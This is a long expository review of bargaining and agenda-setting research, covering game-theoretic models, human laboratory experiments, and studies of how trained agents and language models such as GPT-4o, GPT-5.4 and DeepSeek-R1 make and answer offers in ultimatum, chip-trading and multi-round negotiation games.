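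Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that a setter with enough rounds gets its favourite policy from any starting fallback if and only if the problem is manipulable. The budget example is not manipulable, because no majority will move away from the median member's 50. In the standard model, problems with three or more separate issues are almost always manipulable.

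Dividing money is also manipulable, and under majority rule three rounds are enough for the setter to take everything. Suppose three voters hold 33 units each, the setter holds 1, and indifferent voters vote yes. In the first round, the setter can take one voter's 33 units because the other two lose nothing. It can take the second voter's share in the next round and the third voter's in the last, leaving it with all 100. Foreseeing this doesn't help the voters, because at every vote at least two of them would be no better off if the plan failed.

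A setter has much less power without a deadline, when the group can always reopen the question, as in models by other economists that Ali and colleagues discuss. A setter would therefore choose a process with several rounds and a fixed end over one with a single round or no fixed end.

When a problem isn't manipulable, the setter may also do worse because it can't commit to its later proposals. An earlier version of the paper, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, changes the voters' preferences so that the setter can get only x. The setter could get w if it could credibly threaten to propose y after a rejection. But the voters know it would then propose x, so they reject w. A software agent whose operator had fixed its later proposals in code could make that threat credible.

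Letting a different participant set the agenda each round can have the opposite effect. Gersbach and Valkanova study the line again, but with a proposer drawn at random for every round. Suppose that members' ideals are spread evenly on both sides of 50 and that the first of two proposers wants 70. If it gets 70 adopted, the second proposer can move the budget to anything between 30 and 70, but if it proposes 50, no later plan can win a majority. Members in the model disproportionately dislike outcomes far from their ideals, so the first proposer prefers a guaranteed 50 to a gamble centred on 50. The group therefore adopts the median member's choice, whereas a single setter would have obtained 80.

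Two rounds are enough if the average ideal is close to the median. If it isn't, a few more may be needed, but only when the first proposer and the starting fallback are both extreme. This doesn't protect a group dividing money, because it has no median plan to settle on. Whatever the split, some majority can gain by taking another member's share.

### Three students and up to three rounds

Agranov and colleagues tested how far people use the advantage of proposing. The players were students at the University of California, Irvine, and at Caltech, where mathematics scores are higher. In groups of three, they divided a prize by majority vote. Each version of the game had 33 to 57 players, who played it 15 or 20 times, in new groups each time. The results come from the second half of these games, after the players had gained experience.

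The games lasted one, two or three rounds. In the three-round games, everyone's fallback was zero. Irvine students played three versions of these games. Before voting on a plan, they learned either who would propose next, one player who would not, or nothing about the next proposer. Caltech students played only the first version.

The first proposer had fewer steps to work out in the shorter games. In the three-round game, the last proposer should be able to take everything. The two-round game replaced that last round with a fallback of 90% for the player who didn't get to propose and 5% for each of the others. The one-round game replaced the last two rounds with fallbacks of 90%, 5% and 5%. A first proposer who reasoned correctly should have kept almost everything in all three games.

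The table gives the average share that first proposers kept when their plans passed.

| Game | Predicted | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| Two rounds, order known | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Three rounds, next proposer known | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Three rounds, first proposer may propose next | 92% | – | 44% |
| Three rounds, first proposer will not propose next | 54% | – | 43% |
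| Three rounds, nothing known | 67% | – | 41% |

Knowing the order made no visible difference. In theory, it should have raised the first proposer's share from two-thirds of the prize to all of it, but the Irvine students who proposed first kept between 41% and 44% in every three-round game. Voters also rejected between 16% and 38% of first plans, depending on the game, when in theory they should have rejected none.

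Proposers exploited a weak partner when they could recognise one. In the one-round game, 86% of Caltech proposals and 68% of Irvine proposals paid just one other player, almost always the one with the 5% fallback. In the two-round game, the cheap partner is the player with the 90% fallback, for the same reason as C in the earlier example. When they paid only one player, Caltech students chose the wrong one 12% of the time and Irvine students about two-thirds of the time.

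Proposers offered equal splits more often in longer games, either among all three players or with one partner. At Caltech, these splits made up 15% of proposals in one-round games, 25% in two-round games, and 60% in three-round games where somebody else was due to propose next. The figures at Irvine were 14%, 51% and 83%.

The votes help to explain why. In every game, players were more likely to approve a plan that gave them more. In one-round games, how unequal a plan was had no detectable effect on their votes, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of unfairness. In three-round games, players at both universities were less likely to approve unequal plans. By then the Irvine voters no longer behaved differently in strong and weak positions, so they probably couldn't tell which they were in.

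Given how people voted, offering an equal split was close to a best response. At Caltech, the proposer would have earned the most by asking for 76% in the one-round game and 53% in the three-round game. At Irvine, the best demands were 73% and 51%. Across all games, proposers earned between 77% and 95% of what the best plan would have earned them.

Agranov and colleagues explain the equal splits as a hedge. Suppose a proposer has no idea what minimum a voter will accept, so that the chance of a yes rises in proportion to the offer $x$. If the proposer expects to get $d$ after a rejection, it gains $1 - x - d$ whenever the plan passes. It should therefore maximise $x(1 - x - d)$, which gives

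$$x = \frac{1-d}{2}.$$

Even a proposer that doesn't care about fairness will offer one partner half the prize if it expects to get nothing after a rejection. If it expects to get 20% after a rejection, it will offer the partner 40% and keep 60%.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the game's difficulty. Everyone had the same fallback in the three-round games, while one player had 90% in the shorter ones, which may have made an equal split seem less natural there. But the fallbacks didn't change between the one-round and two-round games, and equal offers at Irvine still more than tripled, so having to think further ahead probably matters.

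### Earlier experiments and the pirate game

*One Bite at the Apple* (Kim, 2022) reviews earlier experiments with the Baron-Ferejohn game. These experiments consistently found that proposers form minimum winning coalitions but keep less than theory predicts when players can't communicate. The 2025 results fit this pattern and also show that the shortfall grows with the number of rounds.

In two of the studies Kim discusses, players could chat by computer before the proposal, and proposers then kept considerably more. Chat reduces the proposer's uncertainty about what others will accept, and it lowers the amount those others ask for. This supports the idea that equal splits are partly a hedge against that uncertainty. Even with chat, the median proposer kept less than the equilibrium share. The evidence on fairness is mixed. Some experiments found that voters care only about their own share,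 while others found that they also care about the proposer's.

There may be no laboratory test of the pirate game with human players. Neither Kim nor Agranov and colleagues mention one in their reviews of the field. The closest experiment is Kim's, in which a proposer whose plan fails can never propose again but can still vote and receive a share of the prize.

With three players and majority rule, this penalty should make the first proposer more generous. If the first plan fails, the second proposer takes everything, because the failed proposer has no future turn to wait for and will vote for a plan that offers it nothing. Each of the two other players has an even chance of being that second proposer, so the first proposer must offer $\delta/2$ for a vote, compared with $\delta/3$ in the Baron-Ferejohn game. Under unanimity, if players lose nothing by waiting, the first proposer should end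 up with nothing.

The experiment used groups of three and seven, under both majority rule and unanimity. Most first plans passed. When one failed, the next proposer should have sought the vote of the failed proposer, who had reason to accept a smaller share, but people tended to leave that player out. To check whether this was resentment, Kim ran extra sessions in which a random draw, instead of a failed plan, barred one player from proposing. That player had the same reason to accept less but had offended nobody, and proposers were more likely to include them. After seeing reasonable plans fail and failed proposers shut out, people made more equal offers.

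Kim concludes that retaliation and the fear of it explain more of the generosity than concern for fairness does. Retaliation might also explain the 2025 study's results, since a longer game leaves more time for revenge. However, Agranov and colleagues found no systematic link between the terms of a rejected plan and what happened afterwards. Their check would not detect a grudge held against any proposer whose plan failed, however reasonable the plan was.

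Stewart's pirates enjoy seeing a proposer thrown overboard, but they never give up a coin for it. Some of Kim's players seem to have paid for a milder revenge by buying a more expensive vote. If people playing the pirate game were also willing to pay for revenge, one coin might not be enough to save the first proposer.

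## Ways to model and test artificial players

The bargaining experiments described so far used students. Researchers also run these games with artificial players, which can play thousands of rounds at little cost. There are four main kinds of artificial player.

| Player | What goes in | How it chooses | What its behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | The full rules and everyone's payoffs | Computes the equilibrium | What theory predicts under these rules |
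| Statistical player | The rules and an estimate of what others will accept | Makes the offer with the highest expected gain | How much good estimates are worth |
| Trained player | A score after each of many practice games | Favours actions that have earned more | What pays against its training partners |
| Prompted language model | A description of the game in words | Writes a reply that software reads as a move | How this model behaves with this prompt |

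### Solvers

A solver automates backward induction, as *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) shows in a game called Propose-Accept. Each of five agents has a weight, and a team whose weights add up to at least 15 wins a reward. A randomly chosen proposer names a team and proposes how to divide the reward among its members, who must all accept.

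Suppose the weights are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, a proposal needs a combined weight of at least 15 to pass, and the reward is 7 units. In the last round, anyone who refuses gets nothing, so one unit is enough to win each partner. The agent with weight 5 needs two partners, because even 5 + 9 is only 14, so it keeps 5 units when it proposes. The other agents need only one partner each and keep 6. The solver averages each agent's payoff over all the possible proposers, and this average is the agent's continuation value in the round before. It repeats the calculation back to the first round.

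This requires a known last round, but in the main version of Propose-Accept, a refusal ends the game only with a fixed probability. Bachrach and colleagues considered that version's equilibrium too hard to compute.

### Players that estimate what others will accept

A statistical player needs only the probability of each payoff the other players might have, not their actual payoffs. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, wrote one for a game where three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1.

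Suppose a player values red chips at 80 cents and wants to buy ten of them with green chips. An offer of eight green chips would benefit another player who values red at less than 40 cents, and each of the two others has a one-in-three chance of doing so. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore 5/9. The proposer would gain $4 from the trade, so the offer is worth $2.22 on average. An offer of ten green chips would succeed 69% of the time but gain only $3, for an average of $2.07. The player therefore offers eight, even though it expects both others to refuse four times in nine. If they do, it concludes that neither values red at less than 40 cents and calculates again.

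This is a *Bayesian* agent, meaning it revises its probabilities as evidence arrives. The hedging proposer in the previous section, who maximised $x(1-x-d)$, weighed gain against the risk of refusal in the same way. Both rely on assumptions about the other side. Qian and colleagues' agent assumes that others accept any trade that profits them, so it would misjudge a person who refuses insulting offers.

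### Players trained by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Bachrach and colleagues trained groups of five agents for 500,000 games of Propose-Accept. Each agent had its own small neural network, which estimated how much reward each action would bring. The researchers trained the agents on 150 sets of weights and tested them on 50 others, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a good division for each set.

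They then compared the trained agents with two simple hand-written programs. The first divided the reward in proportion to the weights of the team's members. Playing with four trained agents, it earned 17.8% of the reward on average, while a trained agent in the same seat earned 20.3%. The second used a better measure of bargaining strength and earned 18.5%. The trained agents had practised with the program they faced, so they might have learned to exploit it. But the second program still earned only 18.8% when it played with agents that had practised with the first.

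That better measure was the *Shapley value*. If agents join a team one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. For example, a parliament might have two parties with 49 seats each and a third with 2, and a government might need 50. Any two parties can govern together, so each has a value of one-third. The table gives the values for the five-agent example, and what each agent could expect in a single round among solvers if proposers choose at random when several teams would accept the same smallest total share.

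| Weight | Shapley value | Expected share among solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 32% | 24% |
| 8 | 23% | 21% |
| 7 | 23% | 21% |
| 6 | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 7% | 14% |

The trained agents' average rewards were close to the Shapley values for most sets of weights, but were more equal than those values where bargaining strength varied a lot. This remained true even when the researchers told the agents everyone's Shapley value, so a failure to recognise bargaining strength doesn't explain the difference. The rules may partly explain it, because a random draw gives weak agents as many chances to propose as strong ones. In the example, solvers also share more equally than the Shapley value predicts.

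Training these agents is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because every agent keeps changing while the others learn. Bachrach and colleagues warn that the agents may cycle through strategies. Later researchers have entered trained players in the same tournaments as language models.

### Prompted language models

A language model's moves alone don't reveal whether it calculated, remembered or guessed. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues try to estimate how many steps of reasoning about other players a model uses when it makes a choice. Their method assumes that a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players, and so on. It also assumes that players above level 0 usually choose the action with the highest expected payoff, but sometimes make mistakes. The researchers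 collected 30 answers from each model in each of 13 small games, then calculated the average level that made those answers most likely.

The estimates varied widely between games. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.7 in one competitive game but 0.1 in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.1 and 2.7 in the same two games. The score is therefore hard to treat as a general measure of a model's ability. The method also assumes that a model plays to maximize its payoffs in the prompt, so a cooperative model may score low however well it can analyze the game.

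### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one game

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States to play the chip-trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Players took turns proposing trades in a fixed order for nine turns, and the other two decided simultaneously whether to accept. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. Each person earned $4 plus the value they had gained from trading. They played 144 games, divided equally between versions with two, three and four colours.

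The researchers then repeated every game with the same starting chips and private values, first with groups of language models and then with groups of Bayesian agents. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2024.

The table shows the results for three colours. The available gain is the largest total gain the three players could have made with full information and without leaving anyone worse off.

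| Group | Share of available gain | Proposer's average gain from accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, rejected offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

With four colours, the Bayesian agents achieved 73% of the available gain, people and GPT-4o 54%, and Gemini 37%. With two colours, the Bayesian agents' lead over people and GPT-4o was too small to rule out chance.

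People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. People tended to exchange equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often gave many chips for a few. Qian and colleagues report, without giving percentages, that language models usually accepted one another's offers, while Bayesian agents often rejected one another's. The acceptance rate for people's offers was somewhere in between. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted offers, although it was instructed never to propose a trade at a loss.

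The experiment doesn't show which kind of player would beat the others, because no group mixed different kinds. Overpaying another player leaves the group's total unchanged, so the total doesn't show how much GPT-4o would lose by being generous to a harder bargainer. The Bayesian agents also had ideal opponents, because they assumed that others would accept any profitable trade and played against copies of themselves, which always did.

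Generosity may not be a general trait of language models either. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four models. It found that the models took positions at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, regardless of their bargaining strength, while people adapted to the situation.

### Choosing which agent to send

An *empirical meta-game* tests how agents do against one another. Researchers run every pairing of agents many times and record the average payoffs in a table. They then analyse the table as a game in which each player chooses an agent to bargain for them. *CoopEval* (2026) includes tables of this kind, with language models as the agents.

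Suppose two people must each send either a soft or a hard bargainer to divide 100 units. Two hard bargainers usually fail to agree and get nothing. The table gives the average payoff to the agent in each row.

| | Against soft | Against hard |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50 | 30 |
| Hard | 70 | 10 |

If both people send soft bargainers, either can raise their payoff from 50 to 70 by switching to a hard one. If both send hard bargainers, either can raise their payoff from 10 to 30 by switching to a soft one. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each sends a hard bargainer half the time and a soft one half the time, and both types earn 40 on average.

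An agent's *regret* is how much less it earns against this equilibrium mix than the best agent in the table would. A third agent that averaged 33 would have a regret of 7. Self-play would rank the soft bargainer far above the hard one, by 50 to 10, although both have zero regret.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine language-model variants, trained players and simple hand-written strategies. The agents divided a set of items that they valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and achieved the best combination of total value and fairness. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. The language models made fewer obvious mistakes when the prompt gave more strategic advice.

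GPT-4o was among the least exploitable agents here, even though it gave away much in the chip game. The games and prompts differed, so neither result shows how it would bargain in general. The rankings also depend on which agents are included, since adding one can change the equilibrium.

Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. With ten agents to choose from, a two-player game has 100 possible line-ups if the order of seats matters. The five-player pirate game has 100,000, so researchers would have to test a sample.

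### Solving a game and simulating people

Some researchers use language models as substitutes for people in experiments, but a model that is good at solving a game can still be a poor substitute. In the bargaining game that Johnson, Camerer and colleagues studied, people offered each other far more than the equilibrium amount, so a model that always made the equilibrium offer would mispredict them. The benchmark in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* scores pirate-game moves against the equilibrium, so it tests how well a model solves the game rather than how closely it imitates people.

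*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes that people's choices equal the theoretical solution plus a correction, δ, that reflects their limited ability to calculate. A model that has read the solution to a well-known game can retrieve it without calculating it, so its answers lack the correction. This explanation fits a study that Teo cites, in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game than to people's behaviour. It doesn't fit another of Teo's examples, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, while the theoretical solution is never to cooperate.

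In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) tested models as substitutes for people in longer negotiations. An authority and four interest groups discussed a regulation for up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If the agents reached no agreement, the authority decided the unresolved issues. The agents came from four model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

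Without a structured notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't help, and all 135 negotiations with reasoning failed. Reasoning did make some of the negotiations look more lifelike. In a scenario about rationing electricity, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but none ended in agreement. GPT-5.2's agents made a counter-proposal on every turn. A researcher who checked only for variety in the transcripts would have rejected GPT-5.2 and approved DeepSeek.

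Agreement was possible under these rules. Agents that kept private notes on concessions and open issues agreed in 141 of 180 negotiations. Giving agents a ready-made summary of concessions didn't help. Andric also wrote simple programs to play the same roles. Programs that conceded as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs, while programs that never conceded, or conceded only after another player did, never agreed.

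It is less clear that the models bargained badly, because they had no numerical payoffs from which to calculate whether waiting for the authority's decision was a mistake. The programs' success shows only that agreement was possible. Andric had no human players for comparison, but notes that real American negotiations over regulations reach full consensus in about a third of cases. Even if that figure doesn't transfer to the simulation, it is implausible that people would fail every time. The notebook caused the opposite problem with some models, whose negotiations nearly all ended in compromise.

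The experiment shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee realistic outcomes, so researchers need to test a model's realism separately. It doesn't show that better reasoning makes a model worse at imitating people, because the negotiations failed with or without reasoning. Andric also assumed, without measuring it, that the reasoning models were good solvers.

### Controls for a sound test

A player may vote oddly simply because they misunderstood the rules. Qian and colleagues tested people's understanding before the game. Researchers can ask a language model similar questions, such as whether two yes votes out of five are enough to pass a plan. Asking in separate calls keeps the questions from influencing how the agent plays.

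Researchers also need to know which moves came from the model. Andric's software replaced unreadable replies with opposition, which could have caused some of the failures. To check, Andric recounted the results with every doubtful move treated as a concession. In DeepSeek's main tests, this changed at most 3 of 15 outcomes.

Changing the numbers or the quorum helps show whether a model is calculating an answer or remembering one. A model that still answers that the proposer keeps 98 coins in the five-pirate game when a tie defeats the plan is probably reciting the textbook solution.

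Rewording the prompt tests whether the result depends on the story. A committee dividing a budget can have the same payoffs as a pirate crew dividing gold, as long as the prompt also states what members prefer when two outcomes pay them the same. Teo proposes rewording to test whether a model is relying on remembered text. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus performed better when the prompt gave them a female identity, even though this didn't change the games.

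Tests should also mix different opponents and rotate their seats, because self-play can't show who exploits whom. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 negotiation games, reports that more capable agents increased the total gain but also took more from weaker ones. More reasoning before each move did not reliably improve results. *LLM Rationalis?* found that better models did not bargain better, but it tested only four.

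Finally, the whole game should be the unit of statistical analysis, because moves within a game depend on one another. If all $n$ games in a sample end without agreement, a standard 95% lower bound for the true rate of failure is

$$\frac{n}{n + 3.84}.$$

For 15 games, the bound is 80%. GPT-5.2 made 225 identical moves in 15 of Andric's games, and treating each move as a separate observation would raise the bound to 98% without any new evidence. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing paired games in its statistical tests, rather than the 1,644 individual language-model calls made across its four studies.

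## How language models make and answer a single offer

The ultimatum game resembles a single step of a longer procedure in which the proposer has to win just one vote. In equilibrium the proposer keeps almost everything, but in experiments people offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often offer half, according to reviews cited in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Responders often refuse offers below 20% (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*). Larger sums move people towards the equilibrium. When economists raised the stake in Indian villages from less than two hours' wages to 1,600 hours', proposers offered smaller shares and responders refused low offers less often.

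### Six models and four sums of money

Araujo and Uhlig tested six language models on the game, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The other player was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, each time in a new conversation. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as responder. The models never played each other, and no money changed hands.

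| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted, average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three types of behaviour. In "Spock mode" a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode" it offers close to half and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away much more than half. The same model can switch between them. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44% on average, but by their estimate for $10, it offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI and about 20% when it advised a person.

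Four of the six models lowered the share they offered by 5 to 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the sum. GPT-5 mini offered the same share whatever the sum, and Gemma offered a larger share as the sum grew. Four models offered people more than they offered AIs, while Gemma offered people about 24 percentage points less.

To estimate what the proposers gave up, Araujo and Uhlig compared each offer with the least the responder would take. They assumed that people accept 25% or more, and that an AI accepts whatever the same model had named as its own minimum, on average. If the minimum is $m$ and the offer is $x$, the proposer could have kept $1-m$, so it gives up

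$$\frac{x-m}{1-m}$$

of the feasible payoff if $x$ is at least $m$, and all of it otherwise. An even split with a person therefore counts as a loss of one-third.

When the models played for themselves against another AI, the loss ranged from 8% for GPT-5 mini to 96% for Llama 3.3 70B. Against a person, GPT-5 mini's loss rose to 60%, while Llama's was 97%. Llama gave nearly everything away, while GPT-5 mini often offered people less than the assumed minimum of 25% and so got nothing.

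DeepSeek lost 100% when it advised a person how to deal with an AI. It recommended offering about 10%, but its minimum as the AI responding to a person was between about 13% and 27%, depending on the sum, so two copies in these roles would never agree. GPT-5 mini's loss of 96% in the same setting is much less significant, because the formula treats an offer just below the minimum as a total loss. GPT-5 mini advised people to offer an AI around 1%, and its own average minimum was also around 1%.

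Araujo and Uhlig's conclusion that the models don't try to maximise the proposer's payoff is too strong, because the formula assumes the proposer knows the lowest offer the other player will accept. The models' explanations mostly describe refusal as the main danger. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make some payout likely. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig also attribute the altruistic offers to the risk of refusal. But that risk can't easily justify Mistral's advice, because keeping $1 for certain pays more on average than proposing an even split only if the other player would refuse the even split more than 80% of the time.

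The altruistic mode may be confined to certain models. Five of the six were open models that ran on an ordinary notebook computer. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer products, including ChatGPT, Claude and two versions of Gemini. Their average offers ranged from 30% to 47%, and none showed the extreme behaviour, but they still gave up 25% to 63% of the feasible payoff. Gu attributes the change to further training on human feedback, though consumer products differ from small open models in many other ways.

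### Does the model notice that the other player can refuse?

Polachek and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the second player has to take what the first gives. A proposer who cares about money should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. The researchers tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each 150 times in every condition.

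Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where they can't, and one of those five did not do so at the highest stake. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it considered how little it could offer without being refused. The other five models gave more in the dictator game. Perhaps this was kindness to a player with no power, but a proposer that offers the most to players whose consent it doesn't need will do badly when it has to win votes with its offers.

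The prompts used the wording and stakes of the Indian experiment, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. Some prompts also told the model that it already had 493 rupees, roughly what some of the villagers had earned beforehand. Having earned this money did not significantly affect the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when told they had it. In a longer game, a prompt that lists an agent's earlier winnings might therefore change its next offer, even if those winnings don't affect the vote.

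Both studies found that models differ too widely for a single pattern to describe them all. Their results on stakes seem to conflict, because Polachek and colleagues found that offers fell steadily as stakes rose for only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the methods. Araujo and Uhlig fitted a straight line through the four sums, while Polachek and colleagues also compared each stake with the next and found that offers went up and down. When Polachek and colleagues fitted a line, it sloped downwards for most models, though less steeply than for people.

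With an added instruction to decide as a human would, seven models made higher offers. Most of those seven already offered more than the villagers did, so the instruction made their offers less realistic.

### Three stages against GPT-5.4

With a second round of offers, a responder who refuses the first can still reach a deal. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studies a game with up to three stages, based on a 1989 experiment by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth. Two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, the second can refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

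If the game had two stages, the second player could demand everything in the second stage. After the delay, that would be worth 40 points to the second player, so the first player would have to offer 40 at the start. With three stages, the first player can demand everything in the last stage, which is worth 60 points to the first player in the second stage. The second player must therefore offer 60 in the second stage and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth $0.4 \times 40 = 16$ to the second player in the first stage, so the equilibrium opening offer is 16.

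In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds, in three groups of 26. One group bargained with other people and one with GPT-5.4. The third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the model's earnings could go to a person.

| | With a person | With GPT-5.4 | With GPT-5.4, earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
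| Games settled in the first stage | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Games without agreement | 8% | 2% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 slightly less than they offered each other, and almost nobody offered as little as 16. Paying the agent's earnings to a person didn't significantly raise the average offer, but it almost eliminated refusals.

Half the time, participants in the third group received the earnings of an AI agent that had bargained with somebody else. They were told this, but had to work out for themselves that other people's pay depended in the same way on how they treated their own opponent. Because their own results counted only half the time, refusing an offer cost participants less money on average. They still refused less often, which suggests that they were thinking of the other person. The result also fits *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier one-shot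 experiment in which people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike but gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

Fu and colleagues also report that when nobody stood to receive GPT-5.4's earnings, all 18 refusals of its opening offers were costly, meaning that the person's counteroffer would have paid them less than the offer they refused. Among people who bargained with each other, 11 of 15 refusals were costly. This difference is weak evidence of spite towards machines, because GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40, the most a second player can get from the second stage, so people could hardly ever gain by refusing.

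GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. That would be the right offer if the game ended after two stages, so the model may have looked one stage ahead and ignored the last stage. It may also have imitated people, who offer about that much in the ultimatum game.

As a responder, GPT-5.4 refused 41 of 260 opening offers. Its counteroffers gave the other player 58 or 59 points on average, close to the equilibrium figure of 60. A counteroffer of 58 leaves the model 42 points, which are worth about 17 first-stage points. In 40 of the 41 cases, the refused offer was worth more than the model would have got from its own counteroffer. The model seems to have judged the second stage well but not used that judgement when answering the first offer.

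### Patience as an instruction

Discount factors like Osaka's 0.6 and 0.4 measure patience. A prompt can give a language-model agent its discount factor, whereas people bring their own patience to a negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied the discount factors of a buyer and a seller, who had up to ten rounds of alternating offers to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas and both discount factors, but not the solution, which the researchers computed separately.

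Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first played against copies of themselves. They agreed 99% of the time and achieved 95% of the largest possible joint profit. But they took three rounds on average, versus 1.25 in equilibrium. Once the discount factors are applied, they kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% in equilibrium.

The more patient model received more of the profit, but patience shifted the division only about two-fifths as much as it should have. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer should have received about 13% of the profit and received 40%. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have received 91% and received 71%.

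Liang and Xu's results imply that patience accounts for about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience, the model's capability tier, the type of demand and the order of proposing together explain only about 15% of the variation, and Liang and Xu attribute 90% of that to patience. The calculation leaves out the models' provider, although buyers received 40% on average in games between OpenAI models, 50% between Google's and 70% between Alibaba's Qwen models.

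Even those shares don't hold against other opponents. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer took 91%, but when Qwen3-Max sold to OpenAI's and Google's best models in the study, it kept only 27% on average. Much of the buyer's success in self-play therefore came from facing a weak seller.

An operator can also prompt a model with a patience factor that differs from the operator's true one. Liang and Xu varied one side's factor while keeping the other's at 0.9. When the operator's true factor was 0.9, stating it accurately worked best on average for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt made them less patient. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers when the prompt overstated their patience as 0.9.

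Statistical tests confirm that the figure affects payoffs. The size of the gains is less certain, because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and luck partly determines which one does best. They also didn't test what happens when both operators choose their figures strategically.

Some models failed at the simpler task of avoiding losses. GPT-4o mini was involved in a loss-making contract in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%, although the prompt told them to refuse such contracts. Both are older models without a reasoning mode. The three most capable models were never involved in a loss-making contract in self-play. A voter that can't tell a loss from a gain is unlikely to compare an offer correctly with its continuation value.

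### How a possible refusal changes earlier offers

Refusals and generous offers late in a game both affect what players should offer earlier, and we can calculate by how much under the Osaka rules. Suppose that players accept any offer that leaves them at least as well off as refusing, except that each player refuses such an offer a quarter of the time if it is below 40. Suppose also that everybody knows this.

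In the last stage, the first player demands everything, because this succeeds three times in four and yields 75 points on average, while a safe offer of 40 would leave only 60. Those 75 points are worth $0.6 \times 75 = 45$ to the first player in the second stage. The second player can therefore offer 45 and keep 55, which is worth $0.4 \times 55 = 22$ to the second player in the first stage.

| Stage | Who proposes | Offer without such refusals | Offer with a one-in-four chance |
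|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | First player | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second player | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | First player | 16 | 22 |

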